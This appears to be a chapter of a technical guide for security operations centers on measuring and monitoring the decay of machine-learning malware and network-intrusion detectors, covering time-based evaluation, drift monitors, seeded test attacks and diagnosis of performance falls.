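Researchers often test a detector by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This works well if future data resembles past data, but it rarely tests a malware detector on anything new, because nearly every malware family will have members in both the training and test data.

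Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a more realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. The harmless and malicious examples in each test period must come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use.

The first rule should also cover choices made after training, such as the threshold. A team that tries ten thresholds on the test data and reports the best result has used information from the future.

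Breaking the second rule can teach a model to recognise an app's age instead of malicious behaviour. If the malicious apps are from 2014 and the harmless ones from 2016, the model may learn to recognise functions that Android added in between. Pendlebury and colleagues advise matching the dates of malicious and harmless samples in the training data too. The flow classifier does not follow this advice. Its harmless connections are from September 2025 to February 2026, while most of its attack examples come from a public 2024 collection, so it may have partly learned to tell one network from another.

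The third rule matters because many studies report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Since precision depends on the base rate, so does F1. A detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has an F1 of 0.97 if attacks make up 10% of the test. On the example network, where 100 of 10 million daily events are attacks, the same detector has an F1 of 0.019. Pendlebury and colleagues used 10% malware because estimates for Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, but 10% would be far too high for network connections.

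### Area under time

A test that follows these rules produces a score for each month or quarter after training. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the scores in one number, the area under time (AUT). It averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k)+f(x_{k+1})}{2}$$

Here N is the number of test periods and f(x_k) is the score in period k. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 in four successive quarters. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the AUT is the mean of these, 0.80.

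A detector with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15 also has an AUT of 0.80. A SOC that retrains every six months might prefer this detector, but a SOC that retrains once a year would be almost unprotected in the last quarter. The AUT is useful for comparing detectors over the same period, but the SOC also needs the separate scores to decide when to retrain.

Pendlebury and colleagues recommend calculating each period's score from that period's events alone, because a cumulative score hides the decline. If quarterly recall falls from 95% to 85%, 75% and then 65%, with the same number of attacks each quarter, cumulative recall at the end of the year is still 80%.

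Each period also needs enough attacks for a reliable score, so a SOC with few confirmed attacks should use longer periods or stage more attacks itself.

### Measured decay in malware detectors

The best-known measurements are now old. Pendlebury and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, using a total of 129,728 apps. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018. The detectors included Drebin, a linear model that uses features such as an app's permissions, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. They also included MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns in how an app calls Android's functions.

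| Study | Detector | F1 in cross-validation | F1 after training on 2014 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues, tested on 2015–2016 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues, tested on 2015–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues, tested on 2015–2018 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues, tested on 2015–2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

All these figures are for data with 10% malware. When Kan and colleagues used cross-validation with 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin's F1 was 0.98, more than twice its score in the realistic test.

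DeepDrebin aged better than Drebin in the two-year study, with an AUT of 0.64 compared with 0.58, although Drebin was ahead for the first few months. In the four-year study, Drebin did better. The studies used different datasets and numbers of features, so these results don't establish whether neural networks age faster or more slowly than simpler models.

Both studies probably overstate the detectors' accuracy somewhat. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and left out apps flagged by one to three. In the earlier study, this excluded about 13% of the apps in the source collection, likely including many of the hardest to classify. Accuracy may also decline more steeply on Android than elsewhere, since Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files.

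Newer datasets allow longer and more varied tests. LAMDA contains over a million Android apps from 1,380 malware families and covers 2013 to 2025, except 2015. *EMBER2024* (2025) has more than 3.2 million harmless and malicious files in six formats, and a separate set of evasive malware. A detector's score on the evasive set would be useful to a buyer, because attackers who test their malware against antivirus products will mostly send such files.

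Dating the files remains a problem. *EXE-Bench* (2026) trains Windows malware detectors on files collected up to 2017 and tests them on programs from 2019 to 2022. Only a third of the test programs were on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files and records when it received them. For 45% of the samples considered, the submission date was later than the collection date reported by the dataset's author. *EXE-Bench* therefore uses the timestamp inside each program. Malware authors can set this to any date, so some files may be in the wrong period.

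### Measured decay in network detectors

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a June preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests how much the way data is split affects network detectors. It uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset from a test network on which researchers staged different attacks over ten days. Three types of model classified 875,951 connections as harmless or as one of 14 kinds of attack. The table gives the macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each kind of traffic.

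| Training data | Test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A random 60% | The other 40% | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| The earliest 60% of each kind of traffic | The latest 40% of each kind | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| The earliest 60% of the whole dataset | The latest 40% of the whole dataset | About 0.02 |

The middle row shows that the models still recognised familiar attacks in data from a slightly later period. The bottom row covers seven attack families that appeared only after training had ended, and the models recognised none of them. The random forest wrongly flagged only 0.11% of harmless connections, so an analyst would have seen few alerts.

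The random forest can't assign a label that was missing from its training data, so it was certain to score zero on those seven families. It could still have labeled them as some other attack, which would have been enough for a security operations center (SOC). The macro-F1 of 0.02 suggests that it often didn't, because an average that low requires a low F1 for harmless traffic too. The model passed nearly all harmless connections, so most of the connections it labeled harmless must have been attacks.

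This result suggests that detectors may lose accuracy when new attack families appear, but it doesn't show how quickly. Ten days is too short to measure a rate of decay, and the researchers chose which attacks came last. On a real network, the loss of accuracy would depend on how often new families arrive and how closely they resemble old ones.

Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026) ran a longer test in *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used 2014 traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, recorded for 15 minutes each day. They trained two groups of models on January's data and tested them over the rest of the year. One group contained conventional models, and the other used stream learning, in which a model can learn from new examples without being retrained from scratch.

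| Models | Average recall without updates | Average recall with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 59.2% | 81.8% |
| Stream learning | 86.4% | 94.2% |

The conventional models reached their lowest recall, 24.8%, in October. The stream-learning models did much better even without updates, so the choice of model mattered as well as the age of the data.

Horchulhack and colleagues then added a reject option, which lets the models decline to classify an event when their confidence is low. The system stores these events and trains the models on them once someone has labeled them correctly. They claim that this detector can run for up to three months without updates or loss of accuracy.

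The evidence for that claim is weak. The main test behind it still included updates, delayed by 30, 60 or 90 days. Horchulhack and colleagues describe the delay's impact as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the 32.1% difference in AUC they report between the 30-day and 90-day delays. In a separate test with no updates all year, average recall was 84.7% with the reject option and 86.4% without it. They acknowledge that rejecting events did not significantly improve classification, but credit it with keeping results stable.

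Rejected events also raise no alert. In the test without updates, the detector rejected 1.09% of events. At that rate, it would reject 109,000 events a day on the example network, over a thousand times the number of attacks. A SOC could not review them all, and some would probably be attacks.

### Falls that come from the data or the test

There was too much 2014 traffic to label by hand, so an automatic method marked unusual traffic as attacks. If that method became more or less strict in October, the detector's measured recall could have changed even if it handled real attacks as before. The monthly updates could also have helped the models imitate the labelling method. The results are good evidence that the models' classifications diverged from the labels, but weaker evidence about missed attacks.

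Switching to a different test network can also look like decay. The June preprint also tested a random forest trained on the 2018 dataset on CIC-DDoS2019, which contains attacks that flood a target with traffic. On both days of data, it did slightly worse than guessing. However, the share of harmless traffic had fallen from about 38% to 3%, and the attacks were of a much narrower kind. Both datasets came from the same institute and used the same feature-extraction software, so a customer's network could differ even more from a supplier's test data.

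The preprint also reports the effect of adjusting the model's confidence scores using the earliest part of the new data. On one day this restored much of the model's performance, because the model ranked the connections well but its cutoff was wrong. On the other day the adjustment helped little because the ranking itself was poor. A supplier's claim that a model's confidence is accurate is therefore no substitute for measuring its recall.

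Mistakes in preparing the data can also have large effects. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 writes dates with the day first, so software that expects the month first reduces the ten days to two and ruins any test that depends on their order. The 2018 and 2019 datasets also use different names for some of the features they share, so matching names exactly finds only 24 of the 45.

### Audits of detectors that use event graphs

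Provenance-based detectors, which work on graphs of events on a computer, are among the most closely scrutinised. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) rescored 994 alarms from ThreaTrace, a published detector of this type. ThreaTrace's own scoring method gave a precision of 93.8%, but it gives credit for attack-related items near an alarm and ignores false alarms near such items. Only 7 of the 994 alarms (0.7%) were on items that ThreaTrace's own list labelled as attacks.

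An alarm near an attack can still help an analyst, but nearness is weak evidence that it does. Moon and colleagues found that, in a similar detector, comparable harmless items were also often close to an attack. Measured precision also depends heavily on the choice of labels. Another detector, MAGIC, had a precision of 94.4% with one published set of labels and below 0.1% with another. A supplier that changed its labels between two tests could therefore report a large gain or loss without changing the detector.

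Moon and colleagues inspected nine published implementations and found that four broke the rule against using future information, because they used the test's attack labels to choose a model or threshold. In a separate experiment, choosing saved versions without those labels lowered a score for detecting attack campaigns by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a supplier used test labels to choose which version to sell, the product would probably do worse than advertised from the first day, and the customer might mistake the gap for a loss of accuracy over time.

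Many of these detectors set the threshold at the highest score that any harmless item received in a validation period. If later harmless items are similar, the expected number of false alarms is

$$\frac{N_{\text{test}}}{N_{\text{val}}+1}$$

where the two numbers count harmless items in the test and validation data. With 100,000 test items, a validation set of 99,999 gives one expected false alarm, while a set of 999 gives 100. When Moon and colleagues used only part of one detector's validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and test were the same. A SOC that sets its threshold on a single quiet day may therefore see many more false alarms than the supplier did, without any drift.

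In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several detectors with thresholds chosen before the test period. They also removed known faults from the data. In one dataset, Theia, the settings of the program that generated normal activity had changed during recording, so the researchers used only the final, stable part. Otherwise, a detector trained before the change and tested after it might have seemed to decay over time because of the new settings alone.

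They also tried simply listing the program names and file locations seen in training and treating anything new as suspicious. On all four main datasets, this method matched or beat the learned detectors they selected on key measures of alerting. A detector may therefore succeed on these datasets by doing little more than noticing unfamiliar names. Such a detector could raise many false alarms when a company installs new software.

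No study measures what share of reported decay comes from such faults. The evidence for real decay is strongest for Android malware, where large datasets covering several years show big losses. Network and event-graph detectors very likely decay too, but the published rates depend too much on the dataset to predict how fast a particular product will decline.

### What an accuracy claim must state

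A supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" is almost useless as a baseline when attacks are so rare. The table lists what a claim needs to include, using the flow classifier as an example. The results of the five training runs are invented for this example.

| Item | Example | Why the SOC needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test period | 1 to 30 April 2026; training data ended on 28 February | To know how old the model already was when the supplier tested it |
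| Split | All training data came before the test, and nobody used the test to choose the model or threshold | To rule out help from the future |
| Attack share | 400 attacks among 2,000,400 connections, or about 1 in 5,000 | To adjust precision and F1 to its own network |
| Threshold | 0.80, chosen on 20 March 2026 | To repeat the test with the same setting |
| Variation across runs | Recall of 91%, 93%, 95%, 95% and 96% in five training runs; the released model has 95% | To tell ordinary variation between versions from a real loss |

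In the April test, the classifier flagged 380 attacks and 2,000 harmless connections, so its precision was 16%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on the example network would be 0.94%. A SOC that expected 16% would conclude that the detector had failed in its first week. The supplier should report recall and the false-positive rate separately so that each customer can calculate precision for its own base rate.

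Variation between training runs matters when the supplier retrains the model. The five runs have an average recall of 94%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the supplier published only the best result, 96%, a later version with 93% would look worse even if only the random starting numbers had changed. Variation between runs can't explain a fall in an unchanged model's recall, because its weights stay the same.

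The supplier should also say who or what labelled the test data, and what counts as a detection. The flow classifier counts each connection as one event. A product that groups a hundred connections into a single incident may count the whole attack as detected after flagging one of them, so its recall isn't comparable with the classifier's.

A single test measures a detector's starting accuracy but not how quickly that accuracy falls. To measure the decline, the supplier has to test the same unchanged version in several later periods and publish each result. Many suppliers replace their models too often to do this for every version, but they could keep one old version and test it each month. If a supplier won't provide these results, the SOC can run its own staged attacks when it installs the product and enter the result in the model's record as the baseline.

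## Monitoring a detector when most events have no label

A label is a verified answer to whether an event was an attack. A SOC gets labels for the events it investigates, which are mostly alerts. On the example network, a detector with 95% recall misses 5 of the day's 100 attacks, and those 5 are among almost 10 million events that raised no alert. If analysts investigated 10,000 of these events at random, they would find, on average, one missed attack in every 200 such audits. At a minute per event, each audit would take 167 hours. If recall fell to 70%, they would find about one in every 33 audits, so nearly all audits would still find nothing.

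Labels from alerts show how many alerts were false, but not how many attacks the detector missed, because missed attacks raise no alert. Analysts are more likely to find missed attacks if they audit events that scored just below the threshold, since a weakening model may give an attack 0.75 instead of 0.85. This audit would still miss an attack that scored 0.05.

Even with every event labelled, a SOC that watched only overall accuracy could be misled, because accuracy hardly changes when attacks are so rare. In *REFINE*, Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on streams of network traffic to which they had added a sudden change. In one stream, a random forest's accuracy was still 90% during the change, but its F1 had fallen from 96% to zero, meaning it correctly flagged no attacks.

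SOCs therefore rely on indirect measures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that teams without labels often use changes in a model's inputs or predictions to estimate its performance. The table compares four kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | Input | Calculation | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and score statistics | Feature values and scores from two periods | How far the two distributions differ | One number per feature or score | Rare attacks hardly affect the total |
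| Similarity to training data | One event, the model's verdict and past examples | How unusual the event is for its class | The verdict stands, or someone investigates | An attack may resemble harmless examples |
| Error and explanation detectors | Verified errors, or how much the model relies on each feature | Whether recent values differ from earlier ones | A drift alarm | Needs many labels or many alerts |
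| Seeded test attacks | Harmless replays of known attacks | Share that the tool flags | Recall for each type of attack | Covers only attacks that someone thought to replay |

### Input and score statistics

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how far a distribution has moved. The SOC divides the scores into bins and compares each bin's share of events in a baseline period, p, with its current share, q:

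$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

| Score | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0029 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0045 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0275 |

The total PSI is about 0.035. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so this result would not trigger an alarm. Yet the top bin, which produces all the alerts, has grown from 200,000 events a day to 500,000.

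A fall in recall affects the PSI far less. If recall drops from 95% to 70% because 25 attacks move from the top score bin to the bottom one, the PSI is about 0.0000000003. Score statistics can help detect a broken sensor or a changed unit, but they can't directly show that a detector has started to miss a few dozen attacks.

A stricter alarm level creates the opposite problem of too many alarms. With 10 million events in each period and three bins, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.0000004. A test for differences larger than chance would raise an alarm almost every day, because Sunday's traffic really differs from Friday's. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, reports that such tests raise too many alarms when nobody has specified normal variation.

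The SOC's own history is a better guide for setting alarm limits. Statistical process control, which factories use to notice a machine going out of adjustment, sets limits from past variation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for very large datasets whose labels arrive late. The adapted method detected drift more reliably than earlier ones when computing power was limited. False alarms still increase with the number of checks. A SOC that checks 40 features a day, with each limit set at three standard deviations, can expect about 39 false alarms a year from chance alone, assuming normally distributed values.

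Totals for the whole network can also hide a local fault. Suppose an office produces 50,000 of the 10 million events, and a faulty sensor there moves events from the bottom bin to the top bin, raising the top bin's share from 2% to 40%. The office's PSI is then about 1.35, but the network's is only 0.0002. The SOC should calculate PSI for each office as well, though the results will be noisy for an office with only a few hundred events a day.

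A triage model takes alerts from other tools as its input, and these alerts change whenever a vendor renames or adds a rule. *STRAL* (2026), a study of models that screen alerts, points out that a change in the alerts' identifiers does not by itself establish concept drift.

### Similarity to the training data

Transcend, a method from 2017, judges each verdict separately instead of comparing whole days. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, explain the method and present a faster successor, Transcendent. In outline, it works like this:

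1. Set aside past examples with known labels.
2. Measure how unusual each one is for its class. For a random forest, this can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict.
3. When the model classifies a new event, measure the event in the same way.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of past examples of that class that are at least as unusual as the new event.
5. Reject the verdict if the p-value is below a threshold chosen for that class.

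If the flow classifier labels a connection harmless, but only 12 of 1,000 past harmless connections were at least as unusual, the p-value is 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, the system would reject the label and pass the connection to an analyst or another tool.

Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it over the next four years. They chose thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of the apps used for calibration. Without rejection, the area under time for F1 was 0.48. It rose to 0.95 for the verdicts that their best version accepted, but only to 0.53 when they used the model's own probabilities instead of p-values. This is strong evidence that p-values add information that the model's probabilities lack, although the 0.95 excludes the rejected apps, which someone still has to examine.

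They also report an F1 of zero on the verdicts that two other versions rejected. F1 does not count harmless apps that the detector correctly passes, so the zero shows only that the detector would have caught none of the rejected malware. It does not support their conclusion that all of those verdicts would have been wrong, because some of the rejected apps were harmless and the detector may have been right about them.

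Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, and Transcendent rejected only about 26. A flow classifier handles far more events. On the example network, rejecting 15% of them would mean 1.5 million rejections a day, while a limit of 80 a day would allow only 8 per million events. Transcendent is therefore better suited to a scanner that sees a few hundred new files a day. On a busy network, the SOC can still track the rejection rate without investigating each case. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rate as a sign that the model is getting worse.

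CADE, a method from 2021, trains a neural network to place examples of the same class close together, so that an event far from every group stands out. It also tries to explain what has drifted. The CADE paper compares it with a p-value method but, as Barbero and colleagues point out, without Transcend's thresholds, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better.

DriftXpert, a system for network traffic described in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar idea. It groups past connections by the detector's internal representation of them, then counts how many new connections lie unusually far from the centre of their group. On a company's network, the most affected group had 1,926 outliers among 10,326 new connections (19%), compared with 39 among 4,265 old ones (0.9%). A difference that large is convincing evidence that the traffic had changed.

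DriftXpert is much less reliable at identifying which events have changed. In a test where only a small part of the traffic had drifted, its recall averaged 84% across the drifted and unchanged classes, but its precision averaged only 50.07%. With the reported accuracy of 81%, these figures imply that the system flagged about 19% of all samples and that only about 1 in 700 of those had drifted. Zha and colleagues suggest that analysts label only the flagged samples. This would avoid most of the labelling, but if 19% of the example network's traffic were flagged, analysts would still have 1.9 million events to label each day.

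### Watching errors and explanations

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a list of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. It splits the list into an older and a newer part at many points. If the two parts' error rates differ by more than chance would explain at any split, it reports drift and discards the older part. A similar detector, KSWIN, compares the latest results with a sample of earlier ones. When used to track errors, both need a label for every event they examine.

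Published detection delays usually leave out the time needed to label the events. In tests by Costa and colleagues, KSWIN detected the change in the same window of events where they had introduced it. A window of 5,000 events passes in 43 seconds on the example network, but an analyst labelling one event a minute would need 83 hours to label them all.

Labeling only the events the model is least certain about can reduce the work. In *Managing Concept Drift in Online Intrusion Detection Systems with Active Learning*, Camarda, De Paola and colleagues labeled 50 such events from each batch of 10,000 (0.5%). If accuracy on those 50 fell below 95%, their system reported drift and partly retrained the model.

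| Model | Share of events labelled | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | None after training | 99.98% | 23.6% |
| Retrained after every batch | 100% | 96.2% | 1.0% |
| Retrained only after a drift alarm | 0.5% | 98.8% | 1.4% |

The model that was never updated had the highest recall and its problem was false alarms, so the test provides little evidence that the method would detect a rise in missed attacks. The test also used simulated traffic from 1998. On the example network, labelling 0.5% of events would mean 50,000 labels a day, and an attack that the model confidently classified as harmless would never be selected for labelling.

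Another group at the University of Palermo, with several of the same members, developed a detector that needs no labels to raise an alarm. Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, measure how much the model relies on each feature. In one version, the system shuffles a feature's values among the events in a batch and counts how many verdicts change. It then compares these importance values with those from a reference batch:

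$$\delta = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{f \in U}\frac{|I_{\text{new}}(f) - I_{\text{ref}}(f)|}{\max(|I_{\text{new}}(f)|, |I_{\text{ref}}(f)|)}$$

Here U contains the most important features from either batch, and I is a feature's importance. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Suppose importance falls from 0.40 to 0.10 for bytes sent, rises from 0.10 to 0.20 for duration, and stays at 0.20 for destination port. The three terms are 0.75, 0.50 and 0, so δ is about 0.42. KSWIN then checks whether recent values of δ are unusual.

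The terms also give an analyst a starting point, because they show which features the model now uses differently. But the method needs enough alerts in each batch. Drago and colleagues used batches of 1,000 events from a dataset with many attacks. On the example network, a batch that size would contain about one alert, so shuffling a feature would usually change one verdict or none. A SOC would need to use much larger batches or measure changes in scores instead of verdicts.

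### Seeded test attacks

Seeded test attacks avoid the labelling problem because the SOC knows which events are attacks. If a detector flags 190 of 200 replays, its measured recall is 95%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. A fall to 85% is more than six times that, so a single run would almost certainly show it. With an alarm at 20 or more misses, a detector that still has 95% recall would set it off in about 0.27% of runs, and one that has fallen to 85% would do so in about 98%.

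The calculation assumes that the SOC draws a new random sample from a larger library each time. If it sends the same 200 replays every week instead, an unchanged model should flag nearly the same ones, and even five new misses would need an explanation. A fixed set is therefore more sensitive to changes in the tool, but new samples give a better estimate of recall across the library.

A replay tests the sensor, feature code, threshold, exclusion rules and alert delivery as well as the model. It can reveal that an analyst has suppressed a whole class of alerts, which no statistic on the model's scores would show. As in a release test, this works only if the replay passes through the feature code instead of going straight into the model.

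The replays also need careful handling:

- The library should contain no attack that the model saw in training, or measured recall will be too high.
- The SOC should keep the results out of future training data. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise the test machine.
- The system should not exempt the test machine's address from alerts, because an intruder who took over that machine could attack unseen. Analysts can instead match alerts to a protected list of replay times after the tool has given its verdict.
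- Someone has to add recent attacks regularly. A detector can keep flagging every replay from 2025 while it misses most of the attacks of 2027.

The main limitation is that the 1.5-point margin applies only to attacks like those in the library, and may not hold for a technique that nobody has thought to replay.

### Comparative results

The table compares monitors that don't depend on staged attacks. Because the studies used different data, the table is more reliable for comparing what the methods require than for ranking them.

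| Monitor and study | Labels needed for an alarm | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, Drago and colleagues | Every event | Longer than KSWIN's | Many when the model retrained after every batch |
| KSWIN, Drago and colleagues | Every event | Shorter than ADWIN's | At least one, with the random forest |
| KSWIN, Costa and colleagues | Every event | About one window of 5,000 or 20,000 events | None before the change began |
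| Uncertain events, Camarda and colleagues | 0.5% of events | One batch of 10,000 events | More sensitive to noise because of the 95% limit |
| Feature importance, Drago and colleagues | None | "Slight", with no figure | No figure |
| Outliers, Zha and colleagues | None | Depends on how often the SOC runs it | About 19% of unchanged samples in one test |

Drago and colleagues also measured how using fewer labels affected detection. Two adaptive detectors that received every label had average F1 scores of 0.978 and 0.989. When the label-free alarm triggered their retraining, they needed labels for 5.4% of events, but their scores fell to 0.928 and 0.965. That is a good trade if labels are expensive, although on the example network 5.4% would still mean labeling 540,000 events a day.

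A SOC with few labels should start with seeded attacks, because no other monitor described here directly measures whether attacks raise alerts. It should then add simple input statistics, which need few resources and are good at finding broken data. The more elaborate drift detectors are worth adding once someone has time to tune them on the SOC's own traffic.

### What all four can miss

An intruder in the accounts department could copy stolen files to cloud storage the company already uses, in amounts typical of a working day. A few hundred extra connections would not noticeably change the population stability index (PSI), and each would resemble harmless training examples. The model would rely on the same features as before, nobody would label the connections as errors, and replayed attacks would still raise alerts unless one of them used this method.

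Barbero and colleagues describe the general case, in which a new malware family looks the same as harmless apps in every feature the model receives. The model will misclassify the family even though neither the inputs nor the share of malware has changed. More sensitive statistics would not help, because the data don't contain the difference. The SOC would need a new feature, such as which program opened the connection, or a different tool.

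A planted backdoor could be equally hard to detect. If the trigger makes the model classify an attack as harmless with high confidence, a similarity test based on the model's own output may score the event as typical. An attacker can also exploit real change. Zha and colleagues list traffic that imitates a harmless shift as a threat, but they assume that the drift arises naturally, so their results don't show how the monitor would perform against an attacker who caused the drift deliberately.

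Harmless changes are a more common problem. A new backup service or an office move can alter many features at once and set off several alarms, all statistically correct. In the company Zha and colleagues studied, 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections (3.2%) had shifted from one month to the next. If engineers investigate 40 such alarms a year and only two involve lost detections, they will probably start closing alarms without reading them.

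A SOC can reduce these alarms by watching only the features that most affect the model's output, requiring a change to last two days, and checking planned network changes before calling anyone. Each measure has a drawback. The two-day rule, for example, would miss an attack completed in one night.

Outside sources, such as a second detector and users' reports, can reveal some of the remaining misses. Suppose these sources lead to 40 confirmed attacks in a quarter, and the flow classifier flagged 30 of them. Its recall on those attacks was 75%, with a standard error of about 7 points. This estimate is rough and will be too high if the second detector tends to miss the same attacks, but it includes techniques that nobody thought to replay.

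### A monitoring plan

This plan suits a SOC with one main detector and a library of ten attack types. The numbers are based on 95% recall, and each SOC will need to adjust them to its own baseline.

| When | What to measure | Alarm level | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Silent sensors, and fields that are missing or never vary | Any fault lasting an hour | Shift lead, immediately |
| Daily | 20 seeded attacks, two of each type | 5 or more missed | Shift lead repeats the test and calls the detection lead if the result is similar |
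| Daily | PSI for the scores and the ten most important features | Above the highest value for that weekday in the past year, two days running | Detection engineer, next working day |
| Weekly | 200 seeded attacks, 20 of each type | 20 or more missed in total, or too many of one type | Detection lead, same day |
| Weekly | 100 events just below the threshold, and attacks found by other means | Any confirmed miss | Analyst opens an incident; detection lead adds the attack to the library |
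| Each release | The full library on the old and new versions, and a new PSI baseline | Limits agreed before the release | Detection lead approves the release or rolls it back |

At 95% recall, the daily test would raise a false alarm about once a year. If recall fell to 70%, it would raise an alarm on about three days in four. The weekly test is for smaller declines.

The limit for each attack type must reflect how well the detector handles that type. The flow classifier catches only 85% of remote-control attacks, so it would miss 5 or more of 20 in about 17% of weeks even if nothing had changed. Raising the limit to 8 misses would reduce this to about 0.6%.

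If days were independent, the PSI rule would produce one or two false alarms a year by chance, or about 20 with only 13 weeks of history. A new SOC should therefore treat these alarms as informational until it has more data. After a release, the SOC can rebuild its history by running the new version on stored samples from earlier days.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. The only exception to investigating first is an alarm on the replays soon after an update, when the shift lead should roll back the update and then investigate.

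Leest and colleagues found that engineers often choose monitoring rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes. The SOC should write in the model's record the reason for each alarm level and the name of the person who may change that level. Otherwise, someone tired of false alarms may raise an alarm level, and the next shift won't know that the monitor has become less sensitive.

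## Finding the cause of a fall in performance and recovering from it

Suppose the detector misses 60 of the 200 seeded attacks in its weekly test instead of the usual 10. The shift lead repeats the test and gets a similar result, so the fall is not due to chance. Someone should copy the detector's running files and logs before it is reinstalled, because reinstalling it would destroy any evidence that an intruder had changed something.

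If the tool misses a replay of an attack that it used to catch, something has changed in the tool, its inputs or the surrounding traffic. New attack types can't be the reason, because the replay repeats an old attack. If the tool still catches the replays but an outside party reports intrusions that it missed, those attacks are probably new or disguised, or they carry the trigger of a planted backdoor.

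### Two versions, two sets of events

The SOC can narrow the search further by running the old and current versions on old and new test attacks. The old attacks come from the April test of flow-classifier 3.2, and the SOC staged the new ones this week. As in a release test, each run should start from the original connection records and use the tested version's own feature code and threshold. The recall percentages below are invented.

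| 3.2 on April's attacks | 3.3 on April's attacks | 3.2 on this week's | 3.3 on this week's | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 95% | 70% | Version 3.3: a faulty release, poisoned retraining data or an altered file |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% | The new events: a broken sensor, a change in the network or different attacks |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 70% | An input that only 3.3 uses, and that has since broken |
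| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | The live system: a different file on the sensors, a changed threshold or a rule that hides alerts |

The last row can indicate a fault, although it is easy to misread as good news. If the live tool still misses attacks that the same version catches in the test, either the two copies differ or something drops the alerts after the model has scored them.

### The diagnostic table

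Most of these checks need the model record, the version record or both.

| Cause | First check | What confirms it | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor or feature | Look for silent sensors, empty fields and changed units | Detections return when the engineer corrects the input | Model record for the expected units; version record for the feature code that ran |
| Harmless change in the network | Ask the network team what changed that week | Both versions misjudge the same new service, and its owner can explain the traffic | Model record, for the sites and dates in the training data |
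| New attack types | Sort the missed attacks by type | Both versions catch old attacks and miss the new type | Model record, for recall by type and known blind spots |
| Deliberate evasion | Compare a missed attack with its closest known relative | The alert returns when an engineer undoes the disguise | Version record, for earlier attempts and their scores |
| Poisoned retraining data | Run the stored versions on a fixed set of attacks | Recall returns after the team removes the suspect examples and retrains | Both |
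| Faulty release | Compare the time of the first misses with the release times | The previous version catches the same events, and the current files match the approved ones | Both |
| Altered file | Compare the digests of the running files with the approved ones | A difference that no approved change explains | Model record for the right digest; version record for when it changed |
| Changed hosted model | Rerun saved prompts and compare the answers | A difference that persists over repeated runs, or the provider's confirmation | Version record, for the old prompts, answers and reported version |

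The digest comparison should come first because it takes minutes, but a match shows only that the files have not changed since the team approved them. If the team approved a model trained on poisoned data, its digests will still match.

Performance lost to a harmless change sometimes returns without any repair. *A Concept Drift Stream Generator for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a random forest's F1 fell to about 0.4 when unfamiliar traffic appeared, then recovered fully without retraining once that traffic had passed. A SOC whose detector gets worse at the end of the month should therefore check whether the same thing happened at the end of the previous month before retraining it.

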